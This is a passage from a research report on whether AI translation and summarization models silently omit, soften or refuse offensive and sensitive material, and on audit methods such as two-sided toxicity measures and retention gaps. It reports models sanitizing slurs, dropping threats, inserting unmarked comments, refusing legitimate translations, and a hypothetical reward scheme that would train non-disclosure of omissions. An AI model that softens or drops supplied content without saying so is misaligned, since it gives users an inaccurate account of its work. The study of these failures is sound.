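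Grok 4.3 accounted for 48 of the 52, or about one in every 35 passages it translated. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the other four between them, in 5,100 translations. These counts are probably too low, because a passage that loses a short clause may keep nearly the same overall meaning and so never reach the panel. The panel also caught only two thirds of the major errors that one of the researchers had identified in a separate sample. Half of the passages had 34 Pali words or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle whole chapters.

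A simple length check would have wrongly suggested that Gemini omitted more than Grok, because Gemini's translations were on average 5.8% shorter than the human ones and Grok's were 5.6% longer. Comparing lengths can reveal a translation that stops halfway, but wordy phrasing elsewhere can easily hide a missing sentence.

Asking a model to revise its own translation does not reliably fix omissions. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on literary texts with nine models. Revision made the translations more fluent but did little for accuracy, the category that includes omissions. For DeepSeek-V3, a general instruction to improve the text raised fluency by 2.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2. An instruction to improve accuracy raised it by only 1.0. A revised translation may therefore have the same gaps, which are harder to notice in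 smoother prose.

### Why toxicity checks miss deletions

Developers also test translation systems for toxicity, meaning abuse, profanity, hatred or incitement to violence. They mostly look for toxicity that the system has added. Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) team wrote in 2022 that a system should translate toxic source text faithfully, but the team's safety measure counted only additions, so a system that turned every insult into a polite remark would have passed.

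García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, call both added and deleted toxicity "a significant mistake" when the aim is a faithful translation. They focus on additions, which they argue damage users' trust more. Their method runs a toxicity classifier on the translation as the model writes it. If the classifier detects toxicity, ReSeTOX adjusts the model's attention to favour milder words, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original word probabilities.

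ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages, but some of its repairs omit part of the source. A Catalan translation of "It's hard being a shaggy veteran" had an obscenity in place of "shaggy". ReSeTOX produced "És difícil ser un veterà" ("It's hard being a veteran"), which leaves out "shaggy" altogether but counts as a complete success on the toxicity measure.

The 57% figure comes from test sentences that were harmless in English, so any toxicity in the translations was an error. As García Gilabert and colleagues describe it, the classifier checks only the translation, so a correct translation of the slur in the shopkeeper's statement could trigger the same adjustment. They did not test that case.

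Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, do compare the two sides. Their paper presents Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages and a toxicity classifier called OmniTOX. They correct each toxicity score for the classifier's bias in that language and calculate:

Δ = toxicity of the translation − toxicity of the source

They flag a translation only if Δ is above a threshold and the classifier gives the translation more than a 20% probability of being toxic. If the shopkeeper's sentence scores 4 in Polish and its sanitized translation scores −1, Δ is −5, so the check does not flag the translation despite the large fall in score.

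Alastruey and colleagues tested four translation systems on sentences written to be non-toxic. All four had flagging rates below 1.5%, and Alastruey and colleagues conclude that the systems "reliably preserve the toxicity profile of source texts". Because the sentences contained no abuse to remove, the result is evidence only about whether the systems add toxicity.

### A two-sided measure

The 2021 critical-error task at WMT, an annual machine translation competition, is a precedent. As García Gilabert and colleagues describe it, systems had to predict whether a translated sentence contained a critical error, and critical errors included both added and deleted toxicity. Each prediction was a single yes or no, so a system's overall score would not show whether it could detect deletions.

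Omnilingual MT's formula needs only a second rule to report the two separately:

- added toxicity: Δ > a, and the translation is probably toxic
- deleted toxicity: Δ < −d, and the source is probably toxic

Developers can set the threshold a using harmless sentences, as Alastruey and colleagues did. To set the threshold d, they would need good human translations of abusive text, because a faithful translation of an insult may score somewhat lower than the original.

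The deletion rate should also be a share of the toxic source sentences, not of all sentences. If a system softens 40 of the 50 abusive sentences in a 10,000-sentence file, those 40 are 80% of the abusive sentences but only 0.4% of the file. Averaging Δ over the file would also be misleading, since a rise of 5 in one sentence cancels a fall of 5 in another.

A two-sided measure would directly test whether language models soften abuse they were only asked to translate. It would still depend on the classifier, and OmniTOX has an average AUROC of 0.86 across 30 languages, so someone who reads both languages would have to check the flags. It would also miss losses that don't change the level of toxicity. Δ might hardly change if a translation kept the slur but dropped the arson threat, and it probably wouldn't change at all if the translation dropped "the boy had wet himself". Finding those gaps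 would require word alignment, contrastive conditioning or a bilingual reader.

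## Do models soften offensive or painful content without being asked?

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, toned down most of the offensive sentences that researchers asked it to reword, although their instruction did not mention tone. There is less evidence on translation, and it is more mixed. Very few published studies test for unrequested softening, and those that do use single sentences or short passages rather than the whole documents that people give AI systems at work.

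### GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 sensitive words and phrases, mostly from dictionaries of slang and taboo language. They focused on racial slurs against Black people, insults aimed at gay and transgender people, and misogynistic terms. For each expression, they took up to 45 sentences from a large collection of web pages, for a total of 23,347 sentences of 3 to 40 words.

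They then gave GPT-4o-mini every sentence three times with the instruction "Paraphrase the following sentence". The model refused in only 232 of its 70,041 replies, or about one in 300. An auditor who counted refusals would have concluded that the model had almost no trouble with this material.

But the paraphrases were often much milder than the originals. One original greets somebody with a homophobic slur and then asks, in crude terms, about the HIV risk of oral sex. The same model, given the same prompt, produced three paraphrases that softened it by different amounts. All three dropped the slur. Two replaced it with "individual", and the third began "Hey there". Two also replaced the crude description of the sex act, while the other kept it word for word.

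To measure the change, ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated 1,250 of the originals and one paraphrase of each. They used four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4), which covers obscene and highly offensive language. Two people rated each sentence without knowing whether it was an original or a paraphrase. The researchers ended up with labels for 2,269 of the 2,500 sentences and calculated an average shift for each level:

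Δ(c) = (1 / N) × Σ (level of the paraphrase − c)

Here c is the level of the original, and N is the number of paraphrases of sentences at that level. A taboo sentence with an informal paraphrase adds 2 − 4 = −2 to the sum.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal (2) | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory (3) | 37.9% | −0.87 |
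| Taboo (4) | 15.6% | −1.70 |

About half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) became informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. Ferrara and colleagues treat shifts smaller than 0.5 as negligible, so by their standard only the taboo and derogatory levels changed.

### How far the paraphrase result goes

Some of the drop would have appeared even if the model had changed nothing, because taboo is the highest level and inconsistent rating of a taboo sentence can only lower its second score. The paper gives no figure for how often the two raters agreed. But if inconsistent rating explained the whole drop, about as many sentences would have moved from informal to taboo as from taboo to informal. Ferrara and colleagues checked for that balance with Bowker's test and found the movement clearly lopsided (p < 0.0001). The direction of the shift is therefore well supported, but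 its exact size is less certain.

A bigger gap is the lack of human paraphrases for comparison. A person given the same instruction might also have written something milder, because paraphrasing requires different words and many slurs have no equally offensive synonym that fits the sentence. A translation should also convey the original's force, so the experiment may overstate how much GPT-4o-mini would soften a translation.

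Also, the four levels measure register (how formal or crude the wording is), not how much information survives. "It's fucking cold" could become "It's very cold" and drop from taboo to informal without losing any facts. If a paraphrase of the shopkeeper's statement changed the insult to "derogatory remarks about his background", the score would also fall, but the reader would no longer know which group the attacker had abused. The average shift therefore doesn't show whether paraphrases lost information or only changed the register.

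Published repeats of the experiment on newer models are hard to find, although it would be cheap to run again. The most expensive part is the human rating, which Ferrara and colleagues tried to replace with six small open models. The most accurate of them chose the right level only 52% of the time. Several tended to give the original and its paraphrase the same level. Qwen 2.5 14B estimated the average drop for taboo sentences at 0.60, compared with the experts' 1.70. A simple neural network trained on the experts' labels was only slightly more accurate (55%), but it estimated the drop at 1.67. An organisation that uses an LLM judge to detect softening should first check it against human ratings, because it may rate the two versions about the same.

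### Taboo language in translation

Studies of translation do not show the same strong tendency. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* examined swearing and other taboo expressions in two English-language films. ChatGPT most often translated a taboo expression with another one, while the professional subtitles most often left it out. Changing the prompt had little effect on ChatGPT's choices.

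The study treats the subtitlers' deletions as sensitivity to Indonesian culture and ChatGPT's bluntness as a weakness, but a viewer who wanted to know what the characters said would disagree. The comparison is uneven, since subtitlers have limited room on the screen and may have to follow a house style. Two films in one language pair cannot establish how ChatGPT translates in general, but they show that it doesn't always soften what it translates.

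*Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* compares English translations of expressions from *Woman at Point Zero*, a novel by the Egyptian feminist Nawal El Saadawi about a woman who suffers repeated violence and sexual exploitation. On Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), Sherif Hetata's published translation scored 99.78%, ChatGPT's 98.97% and DeepSeek's 98.12%. The paper gives its sample as 20 expressions in some places and 50 in others. With either number, a handful of errors could account for the differences.

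According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT and DeepSeek "tend to neutralize, weaken, or misinterpret" culturally loaded language. The paper's eight worked examples mostly show misinterpretation. For example, ChatGPT invented a line in which the narrator curls her lips to spit in a man's face, and DeepSeek added "In his dream" to a description of a nipple. In another passage, the human translator omitted the detail that the narrator wore no bra, while both AI systems kept it.

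In the clearest case of softening, DeepSeek translated an insult as "You wretched woman", where Hetata had "slut, bitch". ChatGPT translated it literally, which the paper also counts as weaker than Hetata's version. But the Arabic, as the paper quotes it, calls the woman "daughter of the..." and breaks off before the last word, so Hetata's version is arguably stronger than the original. A checker who used it as the reference would overstate how much the AI systems softened the insult.

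These passages are also some of the only evidence about painful content rather than offensive words. ChatGPT translated a description of genital mutilation without error, and DeepSeek kept the explicit reference but changed the pocketknife to a dagger. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence comes from one novel, and the published translation may have been in a model's training data. Ferrara and colleagues chose their sentences for their slurs and slang, so their results do not show how GPT-4o-mini would handle a plain sentence such as "the boy had wet himself". The same problem arises with Holocaust testimony, where the stakes are much higher.

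### Refusals and rewriting by AI translators

Some models refuse to translate abuse instead of softening it. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta looked for toxic posts in 17 languages by translating posts into English and running an English toxicity classifier on the translations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model trained to follow instructions safely, refused to translate some of the posts, so they never reached the classifier. After the researchers trained the model further on translation examples, its refusal rate fell in every language.

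The refusal rates come from an automatic detector whose reliability varied by language. When people checked samples of the outputs it flagged, all of those in German and Thai were real refusals, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were. The retrained model translated every post in the samples.

The same paper contains indirect evidence that a larger model, GPT-4o, does not remove all abuse when it translates. When GPT-4o translated French comments into English, the classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.88, matching the best classifier trained on similar French comments. If GPT-4o had removed all the abuse, the classifier would have had almost nothing to detect. But AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so it could stay high if GPT-4o made every insult somewhat milder but still harsher than an ordinary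 comment.

Models sometimes refuse even when the user asks for a milder version. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hatred, and they refused between 3% and 32% of the requests. The offensive words in the supplied text may trigger these refusals, since the task itself is harmless.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, tried using language models to translate news and found refusals, softening and unmarked additions. The project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, a less formal source, describes mainstream articles that models refused to translate because the story conflicted with the developer's values. Models also changed the tone of political texts. In one example, "Bidenomics" became "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on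 Biden look neutral. In a more extreme case, a model rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

The post also warns that models insert their own comments without marking them as translators' notes. For example, a model translating a Russian government statement about removing Nazis from Ukraine might add a sentence calling the claim false. A reader who didn't know Russian could take that sentence for an admission by the Russian government.

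A second post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, reports that models refuse to translate news about Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination at "vastly higher rates" than other news. It describes such stories as "quietly excluded" from the translated stream. The models refuse openly, but a program that discards the refusals would hide the missing stories from the analyst. The same could happen in the news app built on Apple's model.

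Neither post names the models or gives the number of articles. Both are undated, but the examples suggest that GDELT wrote them during Biden's presidency. GDELT was using the technology on real news, and its posts are a good guide to what a proper study should look for. However, they cannot show how common these failures are, and current models may behave differently.

### What might cause the softening

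Preference training is usually suspected of causing this softening. People or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This training is effective at reducing abusive output. Ferrara and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for a standard test, on which toxic output fell from 6.48% with GPT-3.5 to 0.73% with GPT-4.

A faithful paraphrase of an insult is also insulting. If preference training rarely includes examples where repeating abuse is the right answer, the model may learn to prefer mild wording everywhere. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that this kind of training causes the softening they measured, but their experiment cannot test that explanation because it compares the input and output of one finished model. A direct test would run the same sentences through a model before and after preference training and compare the average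 shifts.

*Translate, then Detect* comes closer to a causal test because it started with one model and changed only its training. The result suggests that the refusals came from Llama's earlier training and weren't inevitable when translating abuse. But the paper measured refusals, not softening. Further training on other harmless tasks might also have weakened the model's caution, so it is unclear whether the translation examples themselves made the difference.

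A model could also learn to soften from the human translations in its training data, since professional subtitlers often do so. The Arabic study cites earlier research on 40 swear words and taboo expressions in the film *Training Day*, most of which the Arabic subtitles omitted or replaced with euphemisms. But imitation alone would not explain the Indonesian result, because ChatGPT kept more of the taboo language than the human subtitlers did.

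### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Newer training methods could encourage partial answers more directly. Older safety training taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which judges the answer instead of the request. During training, one grader scores the answer's safety (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

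r = h × s

An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal scores very low. The model scores highest by giving as much help as the safety rules allow. An answer can also score well on helpfulness through "transparent, well-reasoned refusals" and useful alternatives.

The method seems to work well for its purpose. Human reviewers compared GPT-5 with o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts. Most of the prompts concerned or resembled requests for help with wrongdoing. The reviewers found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%, and they rated GPT-5's answers as safe more often.

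The formula could have an unwanted effect on a task like the clerk's translation. OpenAI has not published scores for such a case, so the numbers below are made up:

| Output | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full translation, insult accepted as part of the source | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full translation, marked down for the insult | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Softened with a note, grader deducts for the gap | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
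| Softened silently, grader notices the gap | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Softened silently, grader misses the gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the safety grader doesn't penalize a translator for conveying somebody else's words, the full translation gets top marks and softening it has no advantage. If the grader does penalize the insult, softening raises the safety score, and the overall reward depends on whether the helpfulness grader detects what is missing. That grader is given the user's prompt, so it could compare a pasted document with the translation. But the LLM judges that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes were poor at detecting omissions. A grader with that weakness would give full marks to a translation that left out the insult without saying so and deduct points from one that disclosed the omission, which would train the model not to disclose omissions.

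There is no direct evidence that this happens. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a user asks for the details of a circuit for igniting fireworks, and GPT-5 discloses the omission by first stating which information it will not give. Their evaluation doesn't measure how often the model does this. On its four-point scale, a flat refusal gets 1 and a partial answer gets 3, and the definition of a 3 doesn't mention whether the answer is labeled as partial. Safe-completions also can't explain GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, because OpenAI released that model a year before it introduced the method with GPT-5.

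Other researchers have tried to make models more helpful while keeping the refusal visible. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had seven open models rewrite their own answers to sensitive questions, then trained each model on the rewrites that an LLM judge considered more helpful. They instructed the models to "preserve the refusal and then add helpful content" when rewriting a refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge preferred the retrained model's answers 89.7% of the time, with almost no change in safety, but two Mistral models got worse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and alternatives.

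Both methods suggest that developers can make answers more useful without hiding omissions. But SHARD's tests used questions such as how to plan a violent protest, where the model selects what information to provide. In a translation, the information is already in the user's document, and the user needs to know whether any of it was left out. A model that openly declines dangerous questions could still soften a witness statement without telling the user.

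### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version let a model transform "restricted" content that the user provided, such as sensitive personal data, even where it should not produce that content from scratch. The exception was sexual content involving minors, which the model could not transform either. Under a rule like this, the sensitivity of material in a document is not in itself a reason to leave it out of a translation.

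OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells the model to "be explicit" when it cannot fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions or refuse. A model that translated everything except the threat would therefore have to disclose the omission. The rule is less clear about softening, because a translation that reduced the threat to "threatened him" could arguably count as fulfilling the instruction. The Spec also says that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

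It also describes a source of silent omission unrelated to sensitive content. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens what the model receives, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know this. Someone who pasted in a long statement in the morning and asked for a translation in the afternoon might get one based on only part of it.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcement of a larger revision on October 29, which reorganized the guidance around five values. Two of them, "faithfulness to human intent" and "honesty and transparency", support translating what the user supplied and disclosing any omissions. A third, harm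 minimization, could instead favor softening the text.

Anthropic has a more direct rule on disclosure. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, its Claude models may help with only part of a task, but they should be open about declining and should not present a watered-down result as a full one. Claude does not always have to give its reasons, but presenting a softened translation as complete would break the rule.

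Written rules are weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results from a test of how well the company's models follow the February 2025 version. *OpenAI revises Model Spec for enhanced AI behavior*, a news report, describes a set of challenging prompts on which the models did substantially better than they had the previous May. The test covered the Spec's principles in general, so to find out whether models follow the rules that matter here, a developer would have to give them offensive or painful documents, ask for complete translations, and count both the softened passages and the notes that disclose them.

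### Whether softening should be the default

There are sensible reasons to soften some text without being asked. An employee who wants the gist of an abusive customer's complaint may not need the insults. People who ask for a paraphrase often plan to send or publish it, and may welcome a version that won't cause offence. Faithful paraphrasing could also help a harasser produce dozens of variants of a slur-filled message, some of which might get past a website's filters. Ferrara and colleagues say that automatic softening "could be highly beneficial" for content moderation. Human subtitlers have softened films for decades, and most viewers apparently haven't objected.

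The model often doesn't know why the user wants the text. A complaints clerk and a police clerk could paste in the same paragraph with the same instruction, but an insult that is a nuisance to the complaints clerk may be evidence of a hate crime to the police clerk. A moderator deciding whether a post breaks the rules on slurs also needs the slur. If the model softens the wording without flagging it, neither the police clerk nor the moderator can correct the mistake, because they don't know the model changed anything.

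A brief note, such as "I have softened two insults; ask if you need the exact wording", solves most of this problem. It spares the complaints clerk the abuse and lets the police clerk request the original wording. The model can still decline to supply it when there is good reason for caution.

The main objection to such notes is that nobody may read them in a job that processes thousands of documents, and a comment in the middle of a translation can corrupt the data, as in GDELT's example of a correction inserted into a Russian statement. Developers can avoid these problems by putting notes in a separate field, with the location of each change, so that a program can count them and send the affected documents to a person.

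A model asked to list its changes may not report softening, for example if it produced "individual" simply because that was the most likely word. A second check would help, either by a bilingual reader or with the two-sided toxicity measure. In translation, transcription and extraction, the user has asked for the content of the source, so the safer default is to keep the language as strong as the original and soften it only on request.

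## How can selective omission be told apart from ordinary shortening?

Every summary leaves things out, so one missing fact can't show that a system avoids a certain kind of content. Suppose a duty sergeant asks for a short summary of a shopkeeper's statement, and the summary omits an insult and an arson threat. The system may tend to drop abusive material, or it may have dropped those two details by chance while shortening the statement. To find out which, an auditor has to compare how often the system drops sensitive facts with how often it drops equally important facts that aren't sensitive.

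### The retention gap

The difference between those two rates is the retention gap:

retention gap = coverage of neutral facts − coverage of sensitive facts of equal salience

Suppose an auditor has two systems summarize 50 witness statements, which together contain 200 neutral key facts and 50 sensitive ones:

| System | Neutral facts kept | Sensitive facts kept | All facts kept | Retention gap |
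|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 74% | 30 points |
| B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 50% | 2 points |

System B leaves out far more, but it drops both kinds of fact at about the same rate, as ordinary shortening would. System A is the one to worry about, even though its coverage score is better. The paraphrase study by Ferrara and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that GPT-4o-mini toned down taboo sentences far more than informal ones.

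A single document can't give a reliable gap. The clerk's silent translation dropped the insult and the threat but kept the other eight facts, a gap of 100 points. A system that dropped two of the ten facts at random would drop both of these only one time in 45. But the two facts share a sentence, so one slip could have removed both. The auditor might also have chosen the category after seeing what was missing, and almost any two missing facts have something in common. An auditor can reduce both risks by labeling the sensitive facts before running the system and spreading them over many documents. Even with 250 facts, System A's gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and that assumes the system keeps or drops each fact independently.

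Fairness researchers have defined similar measures for multi-document summaries. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes Equal Coverage, which tests whether a single summary covers documents from different social groups equally well. Its companion measure, Coverage Parity, tests whether the same group is covered less well across a whole collection, as *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) explains. A system that favoured women's reviews in half of its summaries and men's in the other half would do badly on Equal Coverage but well on Coverage Parity. Coverage Parity is closer to the retention gap because selective omission is a pattern across many outputs.

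### Salience and position as rival explanations

A system that is indifferent to sensitive content can still have a large gap if the sensitive facts happen to matter less. Suppose it keeps 90% of high-salience facts and 40% of low-salience ones, whatever they are about. If 80% of the neutral facts but only 20% of the sensitive ones are highly salient, the coverage figures are:

- neutral: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 80%
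- sensitive: (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 50%

This gives System A's 30-point gap without any selection. Comparing facts only within the same salience level, high or low, reduces the gap to zero.

The auditor therefore needs a salience estimate for every fact. For medical summaries, the salience scores from *OmitEHR* would let an auditor pair each sensitive fact with a neutral one of similar salience. But those scores reflect clinicians' habits, so if clinicians avoid painful subjects too, the pairing would hide the selective omission the auditor is looking for. Having the intended readers rate the facts is more work but avoids this problem.

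An omission that looks selective may also be explained by where the content appears in the document. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize debates in the European Parliament and measured how well each summary represented each speaker. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented left-of-centre parties better, mostly because they left out speakers from other parties rather than misrepresenting them. An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not remove these biases.

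The insult and the threat come early in the shopkeeper's statement, but in a long file they could easily fall in the middle. An auditor can move the sensitive passage around in test documents to see whether its position affects whether the model omits it. Cunningham and colleagues instead had the model summarize each speech separately and then combine the summaries. This substantially reduced the effect of speaking order, but the party differences persisted, so position probably doesn't fully explain them. The differences could still have an innocent cause, for example if some parties' speeches were easier to summarize.

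### Changing one attribute

An auditor can hold salience and position constant by summarizing two versions of a document that differ in one detail. Rickman did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), using social workers' notes on the needs of older people in London. Llama 3 rewrote each note with the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, along with notes that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

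That left 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. Rickman then counted words on four themes. Both versions of a note used these words equally often, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarizing.

| Words in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
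|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health words and 8.1% more mental-health words for men than for women, while none of Llama 3's differences was significant. Inventing diagnoses for men, rather than omitting them for women, can't explain Gemma's gap. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, 11 of them for women.

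In one pair, Gemma's summary for the man said he had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications", which is closer to sanitization than to omission. Gemma's summaries also described men's medical histories as "complex" more often than women's, and women's summaries tended to open by describing the text instead of the person. A care manager who read only the summaries might conclude that the man needed help sooner.

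The examples are illustrations rather than proof, because these models can summarize the same note differently each time. Summarizing one version twice would show how much variation to expect by chance. The theme counts are stronger evidence, but the test behind them treats every word as independent, even though words from one summary tend to occur together. The pattern did reappear when Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial notes. However, the notes were short, and Gemma has changed. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* quotes Google's response that the model was by then in its third generation.

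A gender swap shows whether a person's identity affects what the model keeps. It is harder to test whether a model avoids sensitive content, because changing the content usually changes its importance. If an auditor replaced the arson threat with a threat to complain to the landlord, a good summary might reasonably leave out the new threat. Political material is easier to test, because an auditor can write a report of police firing on a crowd and change only the country and the names. If a model regularly kept the shooting for one country and dropped it for another, the shooting's importance or position in the text would be unlikely to explain the difference.

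### Comparing models

Other models' answers can also serve as a standard for comparison. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from five countries to tell them about 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported. Of the 156,486 answers they analysed, 3.3% were refusals, or "hard censorship".

One study measured "soft censorship" by comparing each model's answer with what most other models said about the same person. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to record whether each answer praised or accused the person in relation to international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80% of the models accused someone of war crimes, for example, the researchers treated that accusation as expected. If a model answered the question but left the accusation out, they counted the omission as soft censorship.

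A model can score low on one measure and high on the other. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of soft censorship.

The soft censorship results don't rule out ordinary shortening. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had the highest omission rates, but they also gave shorter answers on average, and Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length. Comparing each model's omission rates across politicians' regions would help. If Claude is brief about everyone, its omission rates should be about the same for each region, provided that the expected facts are similar.

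Consensus was also rare for the group of most interest, figures born in China. Only 9 of the 57 had any expected accusation of a crime or praise for opposing one, so a single omission could change a model's rate for the group by 11 percentage points. The panel was mostly Western, so details that Western models emphasise may look like omissions when other models leave them out.

The 80% rule can also miss real omissions. When all 14 models give a valid answer, at least 12 must mention a detail for it to count as expected. Three of the models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan, are Chinese. If all three left out the same accusation against a Chinese official and the other 11 included it, the share mentioning it would be 79%, and the method would record no omission. A detail that every model omitted would never enter the analysis.

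### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can look for content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara tried this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), using 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

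DeepSeek blocked 12 topics, returning an error for four and a blank response for eight. For another 72, its reasoning contained words from the topic but its answer contained none of them. The researchers call this a form of censorship, but many of those answers were evidently about something else, which a user would probably notice. Those answers are therefore better evidence of evasion than of silent omission.

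To look for subtler losses, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. Among topics about general issues, the word "government" was less frequent in R1's answer than in V3's on 77 and more frequent on 29. However, hardly sensitive words such as "dimension" and "core" were also among those most often missing, so some of the difference may come from how the two models write. The published word counts cover only the sensitive topics, so they can't distinguish suppression from a difference in style.

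The researchers included 20 neutral topics, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics, and none led to a blocked or off-topic answer. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small. If neutral topics failed 13% of the time, as the sensitive ones did, a sample of 20 would still show no failures about one time in 16. Answers on sensitive topics also generally kept a smaller share of the topic's words from the reasoning than answers on neutral topics did. This difference was statistically significant and is better evidence.

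A model's reasoning can also be incomplete, and comparing it with the answer can't reveal a fact that is missing from both. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, yet R1's answers on history closely matched the ones rebuilt from its reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning had already moved away from the question, because of a filter, biased training data or both.

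### Comparing languages and places

If a model answers the same request more fully in one language or country than in another, it is able to give more than the shorter answer contains. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS computer security conference. They used 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, and sent requests to the online models through connections in 12 countries.

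The researchers use "soft moderation" to mean evasive or partial answers, long disclaimers, ethical objections and misinformation. It appeared in 14.3% of replies to German prompts and 24.9% of replies to Zulu ones. German prompts received the most outright refusals, so including refusals narrows the gap, to 27.6% and 33.8%. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious in Zulu because they have seen little Zulu text in training.

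These rates measure soft moderation, which can occur without any omission. One of the statements called gay people a burden to society, and a model replied that it strongly disagreed. The researchers count this as soft moderation, although the model had no source text to omit anything from. The rates also depend heavily on the classifier. The researchers' own classifier found soft moderation in 54% of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT each found it in about 16%. Human checkers mostly sided with the researchers' classifier, but much of the disagreement seems to be about what should count as soft moderation.

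Moderated replies had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others. The moderated group includes refusals, which are naturally brief, so a short reply is not necessarily suspect.

Russia had the highest moderation rate of the countries compared, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but this may partly reflect which models people there can use. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of any model, was available in Russia, but the GPT and Gemini models were not, including GPT-4.1, which had the lowest rate. A fairer comparison uses one model and one set of statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements more than 50% of the time from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil.

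Comparing an online model with a downloaded copy could help find the cause of an omission, because a company's external filters don't come with the download. Lipphardt and colleagues did this for DeepSeek, but their results section reports a higher rate of soft moderation online (26.8% against 23.2% locally), while their abstract says the local version had the higher rate.

### Repeating these audits with a supplied document

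The studies of political figures, DeepSeek's reasoning and global moderation all used open questions or statements, so the researchers had to infer what a complete answer would contain. When a user supplies a document, the document shows what could have been included.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that gives models Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and asks them to repeat it. Because the task doesn't call for shortening, any missing sentence is an omission. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. The system also repeats the requests over time, which can reveal changes that a company hasn't announced. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing considerably more text related to Israel.

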